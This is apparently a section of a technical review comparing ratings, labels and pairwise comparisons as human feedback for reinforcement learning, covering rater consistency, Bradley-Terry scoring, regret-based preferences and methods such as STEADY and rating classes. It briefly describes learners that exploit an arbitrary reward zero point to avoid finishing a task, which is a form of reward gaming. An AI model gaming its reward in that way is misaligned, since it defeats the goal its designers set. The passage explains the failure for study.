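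Yu and colleagues also checked how well people's answers correlated with what each of three algorithms is meant to learn from feedback: the advantage for COACH, a version of the action value for TAMER, and the ranking of the available actions for policy shaping. None of the three correlations differed significantly between labels and scores (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). The scores used a finer scale but took almost no extra time to give.

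These results don't show that a learner can use the scores as rewards. The researchers used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the numbers. Replacing every 10 with 1,000 wouldn't change the correlation, but it might make a reward maximizer behave very differently. Finding no significant differences between two groups of 45 also doesn't prove that the formats are equally good. Yu and colleagues themselves thought that raw scores needed treatment before use, so they built a filter called STEADY.

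### Steadiness on other scales

Counting only exact matches can understate how consistently a person uses a scale. If someone scores three clips 3, 5 and 8, and later scores them 4, 6 and 9, none of the scores match, but the order and the gaps are the same, and the two sets correlate perfectly.

Fine scales do well when steadiness is measured by correlation. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Everyone rated the same five aspects of the service on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88 for two points, 0.86 for three and 0.89 for four. It rose to 0.94 for eight and nine points, then fell to 0.92 for eleven and 0.90 for the 0 to 100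 scale. People also liked the ten-point scale best.

The differences were small, and the one between the two-point and eleven-point scales was not statistically significant. The task was also easier than scoring a stream of robot clips, because people were recalling a settled opinion of a single place. Still, the study does not support the idea that fewer options make people more reliable. In Preston and Colman's review of earlier work, some researchers found that the number of options hardly mattered, while others recommended five, seven or more than 20.

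A small recent test found much better exact agreement than Yu and colleagues did. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. In 24 repeats, they gave the same number 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, compared with about five expected from random guessing. With so few repeats the figures are rough, but they suggest that about 25% exact agreement is not typical of every rating task. A coarser scale helps, and having two responses to compare may help too.

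Averaging over several people can make even unsteady scores dependable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items, such as chatbot answers and summaries, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average of the 12 was highly reliable on every scale. This says less about each student than it seems to. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

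k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so 12 raters with a mediocre reliability of 0.5 each produce an average with a reliability of 0.92.

Li and colleagues also had six language models score the items. The models' averages agreed best with people's on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. If people and models had stretched the same opinions to fit each range, the choice of scale should not have affected how well they agreed. But this variation could come from the models, whose scores for open-ended answers changed with the scale, so it isn't clear how much people changed their standards.

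### Steady teachers who mean different things

A teacher can be perfectly consistent and still use the numbers differently from everyone else. The scores people gave Georgiou and colleagues' robot for playing the card game Set illustrate this. Each card in Set has a number, a shape, a colour and a shading, and the player must find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of these features. Every board in the study had exactly one solution.

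A wrong selection can be nearly right in two ways. It may contain one or two cards from the solution, or it may satisfy up to three of the four rules without containing any of those cards. The robot made 34 selections over eight boards, 26 of them wrong. The researchers had not told the 36 participants how to score a nearly right selection on the scale from 1 to 10.

They fitted a formula to each person's scores:

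score = b₀ + b₁ × (cards from the solution) + b₂ × (rules satisfied)

Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the rules, and 20 to both. In interviews, people described strategies that matched their formulas. Their scores were not correlated with how hard they had found the board themselves (r = 0.01).

Suppose a robot learns from two teachers who both give 10 to a correct selection. Both start at 1, but the first adds 3 points for each card from the solution, while the second adds 2.25 points for each rule satisfied. If the robot picks two cards from the solution but satisfies no rules, the first teacher gives it 7 and the second gives it 1. If it picks no cards from the solution but satisfies three rules, the first gives it 1 and the second gives it 7.75.

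These teachers are answering different questions about the robot. Asking them to score the selections again wouldn't help, because they would give the same numbers. Averaging their scores would give 4 and about 4.4, which makes the two near misses look almost equally good, although neither teacher thinks so. Comparisons wouldn't settle the disagreement either, since each teacher would prefer a different near miss.

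Georgiou and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by training a separate neural network on each person's strategy. They used the person's formula to score random selections on 10 million boards, each reduced from 12 cards to eight. The network learned to predict the score from the cards alone. They then checked on 1,000 new boards whether the selection with the highest predicted score was the solution.

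The networks found the solution 62.9% of the time on average, with a range of 3.2% to 100%. An eight-card board has 56 possible selections, so the worst network did barely better than guessing, which would succeed 1.8% of the time. Participants who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not have significantly more successful strategies.

Neither inconsistency nor a wrong goal can explain these failures. A formula always gives the same selection the same score, and any formula that rewards cards, rules or both scores the solution highest. One possible reason for the gap is that a network can check the rules by looking at three cards, but must work out the solution before it can count how many cards belong to it. Scores based on rules may therefore be easier to learn from, even though both strategies are sensible.

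The simulations show that consistent scores can be poor teaching material, but not that any participant would have failed as a teacher. Each formula extrapolated from one person's 34 scores to millions of boards that person had never seen. A straight-line formula may miss some of what people do, such as giving a special bonus for being one card short. With so few scores, a factor may also have mattered a little even if its weight wasn't significant. The researchers used only one type of network with a fixed amount of training, so a different network might have learned from the harder strategies.

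### Asking a more specific question

With good-or-bad labels, the two imaginary teachers would probably agree, since both selections are wrong. But they would agree only because they could no longer give partial credit. If they started to approve of near misses, the disagreement would return as a difference in what counts as good enough. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, list five ways in which teachers who use binary feedback can differ, including how often they respond and how strict they are. One of the five is bias:

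bias = ½ + ½ × (share of actions praised − share of actions that were best)

A teacher who praises 80% of actions when only 50% were the best available has a bias of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a neutral teacher. A designer who sees only the labels can't tell whether the teacher is careless or deliberately encouraging.

Another option is to keep the numbers but say exactly what they should measure. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, showed people five recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 scored the quality of each step from 0 to 100, and another 18 said how much of the task was complete, on the same scale. The table gives the average answers at the last step.

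| What happened | Quality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but finished | 62.7 | 89.0 |
| It failed to pick up the stirrer and carried on without it | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| It went back for the missing stirrer | 82.0 | 94.1 |
| It dropped the cup at the start and never recovered | 91.0 | 23.4 |

In the last recording, the robot had completed only one of the six parts of the task, but people gave the final step 91.0 for quality, probably because the movement itself looked fine. Quality scores also varied more from person to person than progress scores did. In that recording, the average standard deviation was 28.3 for quality and 15.6 for progress. A separate test with three simpler tasks found no significant difference in time or workload.

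Progress works as a measure only if a task has a recognisable end, and it leaves out how well the robot did the job. The run in which the robot dropped the cup onto the table got almost the same progress score as the flawless one. A designer who cares about how carefully the robot handles the cup would have to ask about that separately.

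## Asking for comparisons instead of scores

A teacher whose standards soften over half an hour may score the same clip 6 at the start and 7 at the end. This change hardly matters when the teacher compares two clips side by side, because softer standards would raise both scores. The teacher only has to say which clip is better, and a program works out the scores.

### How choices become numbers

Most such programs use the Bradley-Terry model. With its logistic function written out, the probability that a person prefers clip A, with score r_A, to clip B, with score r_B, is

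P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two clips have equal scores, each wins half the time. A clip that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. A 2-point lead raises that to 88%, and a 3-point lead to 95%.

The program uses this formula in reverse to calculate scores from comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 88 of 100. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C reproduce both results. They also predict that people would prefer A to C about 95 times in 100, although nobody has compared those two. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

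A reward model scores a clip by adding up the rewards it predicts for each moment. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The scores 103, 102 and 100 would fit the same choices equally well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. The zero point is arbitrary, so a learner can end up avoiding the goal, like the maze robot that earned +1 for every step. This happened in the experiments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* on tasks that end. Learners that assumed people choose by summed reward did catastrophically badly without a workaround, even with comparisons from real people.

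The same problem can appear within a dataset. If people compare early clips only with early clips and late clips only with late clips, the rewards inferred for each group have their own arbitrary zero. A reward model can estimate how the groups relate from similarities between clips, but the dataset has no human comparisons across the groups to confirm that estimate.

### Comparisons reach deep learning

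*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, brought this method to deep learning. Contractors read a short description of a task and then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. They chose the clip in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

The researchers changed the basic formula slightly. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even an option with a far higher predicted reward is expected to win only 95% of comparisons. Because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, they also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and removed endings from the tasks. For instance, a robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on.

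On eight simulated robot tasks, a learner trained with 700 human answers came close to one that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, the results were mixed even with 5,500 answers. In Qbert the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a comparable learner trained on the real score, because people favoured any progress towards passing another car. Teachers can therefore reward steps towards a goal through comparisons, much as they do with a reward key.

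The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the learner's experience. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

### Was comparing really more consistent?

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This observation comes from their own work and agrees with Christiano's earlier argument from introspection. They don't report any measurements of it, such as how often people gave the same answer when shown the same pair again, or how consistent people were when they tried to give scores.

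The paper also tests scores against comparisons, but the teacher was a program. It had access to the true reward and reported either the exact total for each clip or which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. The researchers attribute this to rewards varying greatly in size, which made exact totals hard for the network to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The simulated teacher never made a mistake in either format, so the test measured how easily a network learns from each one and doesn't show which is easier for people to judge.

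Better evidence about people comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to say which item in a pair had the higher number. To compare the two formats directly, they converted each pair of consecutive numerical answers into a choice of the larger one, and counted a tie as half an error.

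The table gives the revised results from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
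| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them in six of the seven tasks. This is surprising if scores contain everything that comparisons do, since anyone can turn scores into comparisons by sorting them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, which fits Stewart, Brown and Chater's view that judgment is relative to begin with.

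The advantage of comparisons depends heavily on the task. It was largest for circles and piano notes, where people judged something they could see or hear and there was a right answer. Judging taglines and search results is closer to how a teacher judges a learner. Those tasks had no right answer, so the "errors" are disagreements between people. The two formats differed by only two to four percentage points on these tasks, with comparisons doing better on one and scores on the other.

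The time saving may also be smaller than it looks. The comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so if each item appeared once, people gave half as many answers. The total time in most tasks was also roughly half, so each answer would have taken about as long in either format.

### When scores win

A small calculation shows how a cruder question can produce a better ranking. Suppose two clips differ in quality by 1, and a teacher's scores vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two such scores varies with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. The chance that the better clip gets the higher score is

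Φ(1 / 2.83) ≈ 64%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. Now suppose that the teacher compares the clips directly, and that this judgment of the difference varies with a standard deviation of only 1.5. The chance of a correct choice is

Φ(1 / 1.5) ≈ 75%

To do as well with scores as with one comparison, the teacher would have to score each of the two clips about four times and average the results, which means giving eight answers instead of one.

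This example favours comparisons because its only aim is to order two clips. With many clips, each score places its clip relative to all the others, while a comparison says something about only two. Shah and colleagues analysed this case with a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927, which is like Bradley-Terry but uses the bell curve. If people give n scores spread evenly over d items, the average squared error for each item is

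σ_c² × d / n

where σ_c is the noise in one score. With comparisons the error also grows in proportion to d / n, multiplied by the square of the comparison noise σ_o and by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. So the better format doesn't depend on the number of items or answers, provided there are enough answers. It depends on the noise.

The paper's proven limits on that factor are too loose to settle most real cases, because they guarantee better results from comparisons only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c. The same model gives a more practical threshold when all the items are close in quality and people compare every pair equally often. The factor is then about π/4, and comparisons do better if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c.

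In the example, σ_c is 2, so the threshold is about 2.3, and a comparison noise of 1.5 is well below it. But a teacher who compared two clips by scoring each in their head and subtracting would have a comparison noise of 2.83, which is above the threshold, so a designer would do better to ask for the scores. Scores also have an advantage when the clips differ widely, because a comparison adds almost nothing when the winner is obvious, while two scores still show how large the gap is.

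Shah and colleagues tested this by combining the answers of five people at a time in three of their tasks. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates for distances and piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

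The result for distances deserves some caution. The researchers reported 46% errors for scores on that task in 2014 and 20% in 2015, but the combined estimates stayed the same. The order recovered from scores in those estimates was almost unrelated to the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.085, which fits the 46% error rate much better than the 20% rate.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on that result. They advise designers to try both scores and comparisons on a few items with known answers, and measure the noise in each, before choosing a format.

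### Strength of preference

A single choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the chosen clip is or whether both clips are bad.

The Bradley-Terry model uses disagreement to recover some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If A beats B 73% of the time, the gap is moderate; if A wins 95% of the time, it is large. This works only if people are sometimes inconsistent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the problem with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the learner should take it, but if the prize is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the learner should refuse. A perfectly consistent teacher who compares the outcomes will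 rank the prize above safety and safety above the loss in both cases, so the learner can't tell which action is right.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of importance. Almost everyone would choose $101 over $100, but the extra dollar is a small gain.

One response is to ask directly how strong a preference is, as the slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* does. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking how much people would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. It observes that earlier attempts to include strength often inferred it from a reward model trained on plain choices, which contain little information about it. But putting a price on an answer brings back some of the difficulty of giving a number, and the same paper acknowledges that people often find it unclear how to quantify success, even on a short scale.

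### Choices that no set of scores can fit

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every clip has a single score, but people's choices don't always fit one set of scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the clips equal scores and predicts a 50% split for every pair, as if people had no preferences.

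The model can also fail in milder ways. In the earlier example, A beat B 73% of the time and B beat C 88% of the time, so the model requires A to beat C 95% of the time. If A actually wins only 80%, the order is still consistent, but no set of scores can produce all three percentages. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest probabilities the model can produce, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. A designer can therefore change the resulting scores by changing which pairs people see, even if nobody's preferences change.

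Some apparent cycles in people's preferences come from leaving out part of the situation. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it is startling. A single score for each complete robot could represent these preferences, but adding separate scores for speed and silence could not.

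### The work of comparing

The number of possible pairs grows quickly, since d items form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. Shankar and colleagues show how this can affect people who tire easily. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Each person used three methods, in varying order.

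There were 153 pairs of settings to compare. People had compared about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that rate, about 44 seconds each, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and describing preferences in speech or writing took 6 minutes 16 seconds. People rated comparing pairs as more demanding than describing their preferences on every measure of workload.

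The study gives more reason to avoid exhaustive comparison than to avoid comparison itself. On the questionnaire, people picked settings such as a low, medium or high speed, so they didn't have to judge dozens of videos. A program could also have reduced the number of comparisons by choosing which pairs to show. Eighteen options form 153 pairs, for example, but a person with consistent preferences could sort them with fewer than 60 comparisons. Shankar and colleagues think even well-chosen pairs would demand too much of this group, but they didn't test that.

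Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips for which the predictions of three copies of the reward model differed most, in the hope that the program would learn more from each answer. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also found that longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per second of video. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening.

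Showing people more than two clips is another way to get more from each answer. Shah and colleagues extend their analysis to picking the best of several items, and find that this changes the error only by a constant factor. They cite advice from psychology that people should be shown no more than about seven options, because they struggle to hold more in mind.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a program that lets people compare whole groups of robot clips in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The program sorts the clips into clusters of similar behaviour and displays them on a circular chart. A teacher might select eight clips of the robot falling over and six of it hopping, remove any that don't belong, and say that the second group is better. The program turns this judgement into eight pairs of clips, so that every clip appears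 at least once.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. Grouped comparisons produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. But one answer about two groups counts as several preferences, so the extra preferences were not extra judgments. People also found the new interface harder to use, and one called it "more cognitively demanding". The robots trained on the grouped comparisons earned 60.9% more reward on average, but with only ten people the difference could be due to chance.

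The paper also makes a larger claim, a 69% improvement in reward over ordinary pairs, but this result comes from simulated teachers. They picked groups using the clips' true rewards, and the researchers treat this as a stand-in for a person exploring the chart. When a program chose the groups and every method was limited to the same number of preferences, groups did worse than ordinary pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on a teacher who knows which clips are worth comparing.

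### What people mean by "better"

The usual way of learning from comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The earlier evidence on regret suggests that people often judge the decisions in a clip instead.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. The other escapes a crash with only a scrape. Judged only by what happens in the clips, the first car does better, because it hasn't hit anything yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

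In a numerical example of the difference, a delivery van is five moves from its destination, and each move gives a reward of −1. In one clip, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin that gives a reward of 1. In the other, it makes two moves toward the destination.

| | Away, with the coin | Toward the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | −1 | −2 |
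| Moves still needed afterwards | 7 | 3 |
| Best total possible after this start | −8 | −5 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Regret is the gap between the best total available from the start, here −5, and the best total still possible after the clip. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person judging by summed reward would choose the coin 73% of the time, while a person judging by regret would choose the direct route 95% of the time.

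The two measures always agree about complete attempts that start in the same place, if chance plays no part. The ambiguity comes from showing people fragments. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the learner had got there, which seems intended to reduce the ambiguity.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. The program then learns something close to the advantage under the best possible policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. A learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction, as TAMER does, can use these numbers safely, but the arbitrary zero is again a danger for a learner that adds them up. If the reward model happens to give the best action +1 instead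 of 0, that learner can earn more by never finishing the task.

### Teaching people to compare as the program expects

Designers can look for a better model of what people mean, or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with a delivery game much like the example above. They taught everyone the game's rewards, so the researchers could calculate which clip each measure favoured. Then they tried to move people's choices toward summed reward or toward regret, and compared those choices with a control group's.

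| What the researchers did | People per group | Toward summed reward | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught it in one game, then tested another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small shift | No clear shift |

The first method shows that people can adapt, but it isn't useful in practice because a designer who could calculate the measure wouldn't need a teacher. Training is more realistic. Its effect carried over to a new game for summed reward but not for regret, which requires working out the best route from every position. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

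They may also have had less room to change. In the new game, regret predicted untrained people's choices better than summed reward predicted the choices of people who had just been taught to use it.

In the first game, people trained to use summed reward did so, but their comparisons produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what summed-reward comparisons can reveal. Training people to use regret improved the learned reward functions in both games, even though it hadn't measurably changed people's choices in the second.

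Changing the question takes little effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly toward summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on their choices. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would weigh both what the van had earned and where it had ended up, including any luck. Instead, the question most clearly moved people toward regret, which ignores luck. These effects are uncertain because each group had only nine or ten people, but designers evidently can't assume that people will take a reworded question as intended.

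## Methods that learn from ratings despite unsteady scales

A teacher who compares two clips of a robot falling over can pick the better fall, but can't report that both are bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to keep asking for ratings. A rating applies to a single clip, so the program doesn't have to find a suitable second clip to compare it with. A rating on a scale with several points also records how good or bad the clip was.

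Ratings are also easy to reuse. A program can turn any two ratings from the same teacher into a comparison, so 300 ratings produce up to 44,850 pairs. The pairs relate each clip to all the others, including clips the teacher never saw side by side, though they contain no more information than the 300 ratings. To keep these advantages, researchers have mostly changed how programs interpret the numbers rather than how people give them.

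### Putting two teachers on one scale

Suppose a lenient teacher gives every clip a score between 6 and 10, and a strict one uses only 1 to 7. The simplest correction is to work out where each score falls in that person's own range:

position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

A 7 from the lenient teacher, who meant "poor", then becomes (7 − 6) / 4 = 0.25, and a 7 from the strict teacher, who meant "excellent", becomes (7 − 1) / 6 = 1.

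A common alternative is the z-score, which *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) defines as a person's score minus their average, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. This removes differences in generosity and in how widely people spread their scores.

Both corrections assume that the teachers saw similar behaviour. If the teacher who seems lenient was watching a better robot, rescaling removes a real difference. They also assume that people differ only by a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give an example where this fails, in which one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. They quote John Langford, who tried correcting reviewers' scores as a chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012 and found it "significantly harmful". One likely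 problem is that each reviewer gives too few scores to estimate a correction from.

Percentiles can handle uneven steps between scores. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging image edits, starts from the share of a person's scores that are at or below a given score. If the lenient teacher gives 7 or less to 30 clips out of 100, a 7 becomes 0.30. This keeps each person's ranking and ignores the size of the gaps, but it still depends on people having seen a similar mix of good and bad items.

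Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much rescaling helps with real ratings. The data came from 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model for everyone, then fitted a line for each person that converts the model's output r into that person's score:

score = α × r + β

Here β captures how generous the person is, and α how far they stretch the scale. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moved each person's values toward the group's average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

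τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V how uncertain this person's estimate is. If V is three times τ², the person's own estimate counts for a quarter and the group's average for the rest.

With a single line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points. Giving each person a separate line reduced it to 23.7, and moving those lines toward the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single-line error. Most of the improvement came from knowing how generous each person was. An error of 23 points on a 100-point scale is still large, so differences in scale explain only a small part of what makes these scores hard to predict.

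Rescaling also can't correct the order of a person's own scores. Raj proves that any line with a positive slope leaves that order unchanged, so if the strict teacher gives a worse clip the higher score by mistake, that clip still scores higher after rescaling. In the test, the model picked the person's preferred answer 68.3% of the time both with and without the personal adjustment. Rescaling doesn't help either when two people value different things, as the card-game teachers in Georgiou and colleagues' study did.

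### Is anything left besides the order?

Wang and Shah prove that scores contain usable information beyond each person's ranking, even if people's scales can differ in any way at all. This holds even when each person scores only one item and so gives no ranking.

Suppose the lenient teacher would give a good clip 9 and a bad one 8, while the strict teacher would give them 5 and 2. A program sends one clip to each teacher at random. If the lenient teacher gets the good clip, the good clip scores 9 and the bad one 2. If the lenient teacher gets the bad clip, the bad clip scores 8 and the good one 5. Choosing the clip with the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing.

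But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. The program can use this by trusting the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap d:

P(trust the higher score) = ½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

The program picks the higher-scored clip about 94% of the time when the gap is 7 and 87.5% of the time when the gap is 3. The higher-scored clip is the better one in the first case but the worse one in the second, so the program picks the better clip 94% and 12.5% of the time, or 53% on average. Wang and Shah show that this method always beats guessing, as long as each teacher's scores rise with quality.

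The gain may be tiny, so this is more a reason to keep the numbers than a practical way to teach a robot. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as reviewing papers. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may not even match their own rankings.

### STEADY: sorting the scores into two groups

Yu and colleagues designed their filter, STEADY, to infer from each score whether the teacher meant "good" or "bad", and to weight that label by how strongly the teacher meant it. The filter doesn't put teachers on a common scale. Yu and colleagues assume that a person's scores form two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the person liked and one for the rest.

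The program splits a teacher's first 20 scores into two groups, putting those above the average in the favourable group and the rest in the unfavourable group. It then tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the groups further apart. It measures the separation with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group. When one group lies entirely above the other, this equals the difference between their averages.

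Suppose the lenient teacher's favourable group is 9, 9, 10 and 10, the unfavourable group is 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the next score is another 7. Adding it to the favourable group gives averages of 9.0 and 6.5, a distance of 2.5. Adding it to the unfavourable group gives 9.5 and 6.6, a distance of 2.9. The second distance is larger, so the program treats this 7 as criticism. If the strict teacher's groups are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 2, 3, adding a 7 to the favourable group gives a distance of 4.2 and adding it to the unfavourable group gives 3.0, so the 7 counts as praise.

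The weight depends on where the score lies in its group. If it is further from the other group than its own group's average is, then

weight = 1 + (share of the group between the two averages) + (share of the group between its own average and the score)

A 10 from the lenient teacher gets a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. For a score on the near side of the average, the program subtracts the first share instead of adding it, so the weight never exceeds 1. Oddly, this formula gives near-side scores more weight as they approach the other group, where the label should be least certain.

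The program also tries to keep the groups apart. When a new score could belong to either group, the program usually moves the lowest favourable score into the unfavourable group and the highest unfavourable score into the favourable group. The learner then receives the weight as a positive or negative number.

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues used the feedback from their button-pressing study to train TAMER learners, one for each teacher. They ran each learner ten times on the real robot and measured its return, which could range from −50 to 14. STEADY did significantly better than all four alternatives.

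| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's advantage in average return |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 |
| Raw scores, with 5 subtracted | 5.12 |
| Scores converted to labels: above 5 is good | 4.99 |
| Scores converted to labels: above the recent average is good | 6.07 |

The figures imply that raw scores did about 0.9 worse than labels, so scores beat labels only after processing. Converting raw scores to labels with a simple cut-off didn't help. A cut-off at 5 would count every score from the lenient teacher as praise. The study doesn't show how much of STEADY's gain came from finding a better dividing line and how much from the weights.

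The robot had one simple task, with five directions to move in, and half of its attempts succeeded. That mixture suits STEADY, which always sorts moves into two groups, good and bad. If a robot's first 20 moves were all bad, STEADY would still label the better-scoring ones as good. The scores and labels also came from different people, and nobody was teaching a robot that improved as they watched.

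### Ratings as ordered classes

White and colleagues treat ratings such as "bad", "okay" and "good" as ordered classes, so they don't have to decide how many points each rating is worth. The program learns the boundaries between the classes.

The program rescales the reward model's predicted total for each clip so that the lowest total in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the teacher put in it. If a teacher calls 10 of 100 clips "bad", the first boundary goes between the tenth and eleventh lowest totals. A teacher who rarely says "bad" therefore gets a narrow "bad" class, with no separate correction for leniency.

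For a clip with a rescaled total R, the probability of a class with boundaries B₁ and B₂ is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − B₁) × (R − B₂))

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose boundaries R lies between, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how inconsistent the ratings are assumed to be. With five equal classes and k at 30, a clip in the exact middle of the scale has a 62% chance of the middle rating, 19% for each neighbouring rating and 0.5% for each extreme. Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual ratings as probable as possible.

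The formula for this loss takes the order of the classes into account, although Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, say it ignores that order and penalizes mistaking a 4 for a 3 as much as mistaking it for a 1. In the five-class example, if the teacher chose the fourth class, the loss is about 1.7 when the model places the clip in the middle of the third class and about 11 when it places it in the middle of the first. Their revised method, which also predicts the rating as a number, still did better than the original on six simulated robot tasks, using simulated ratings.

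More rating classes provide more detail but may be harder to use consistently. With simulated ratings, White and colleagues found that adding classes helped a walking robot learn but hindered a four-legged one. In a test with human ratings, one of the researchers taught a simulated cheetah using two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but the test involved only one expert and three runs per setting.

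### Ratings against comparisons, with real teachers

White and colleagues also had 20 people teach simulated robots, using ratings for 30 minutes and comparisons for 30 minutes, in random order. The two formats produced similar results on the cheetah task, and ratings did as well or better on a swimming task. The researchers report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three most successful teachers on each task, but this is weak evidence because those teachers were selected by their results.

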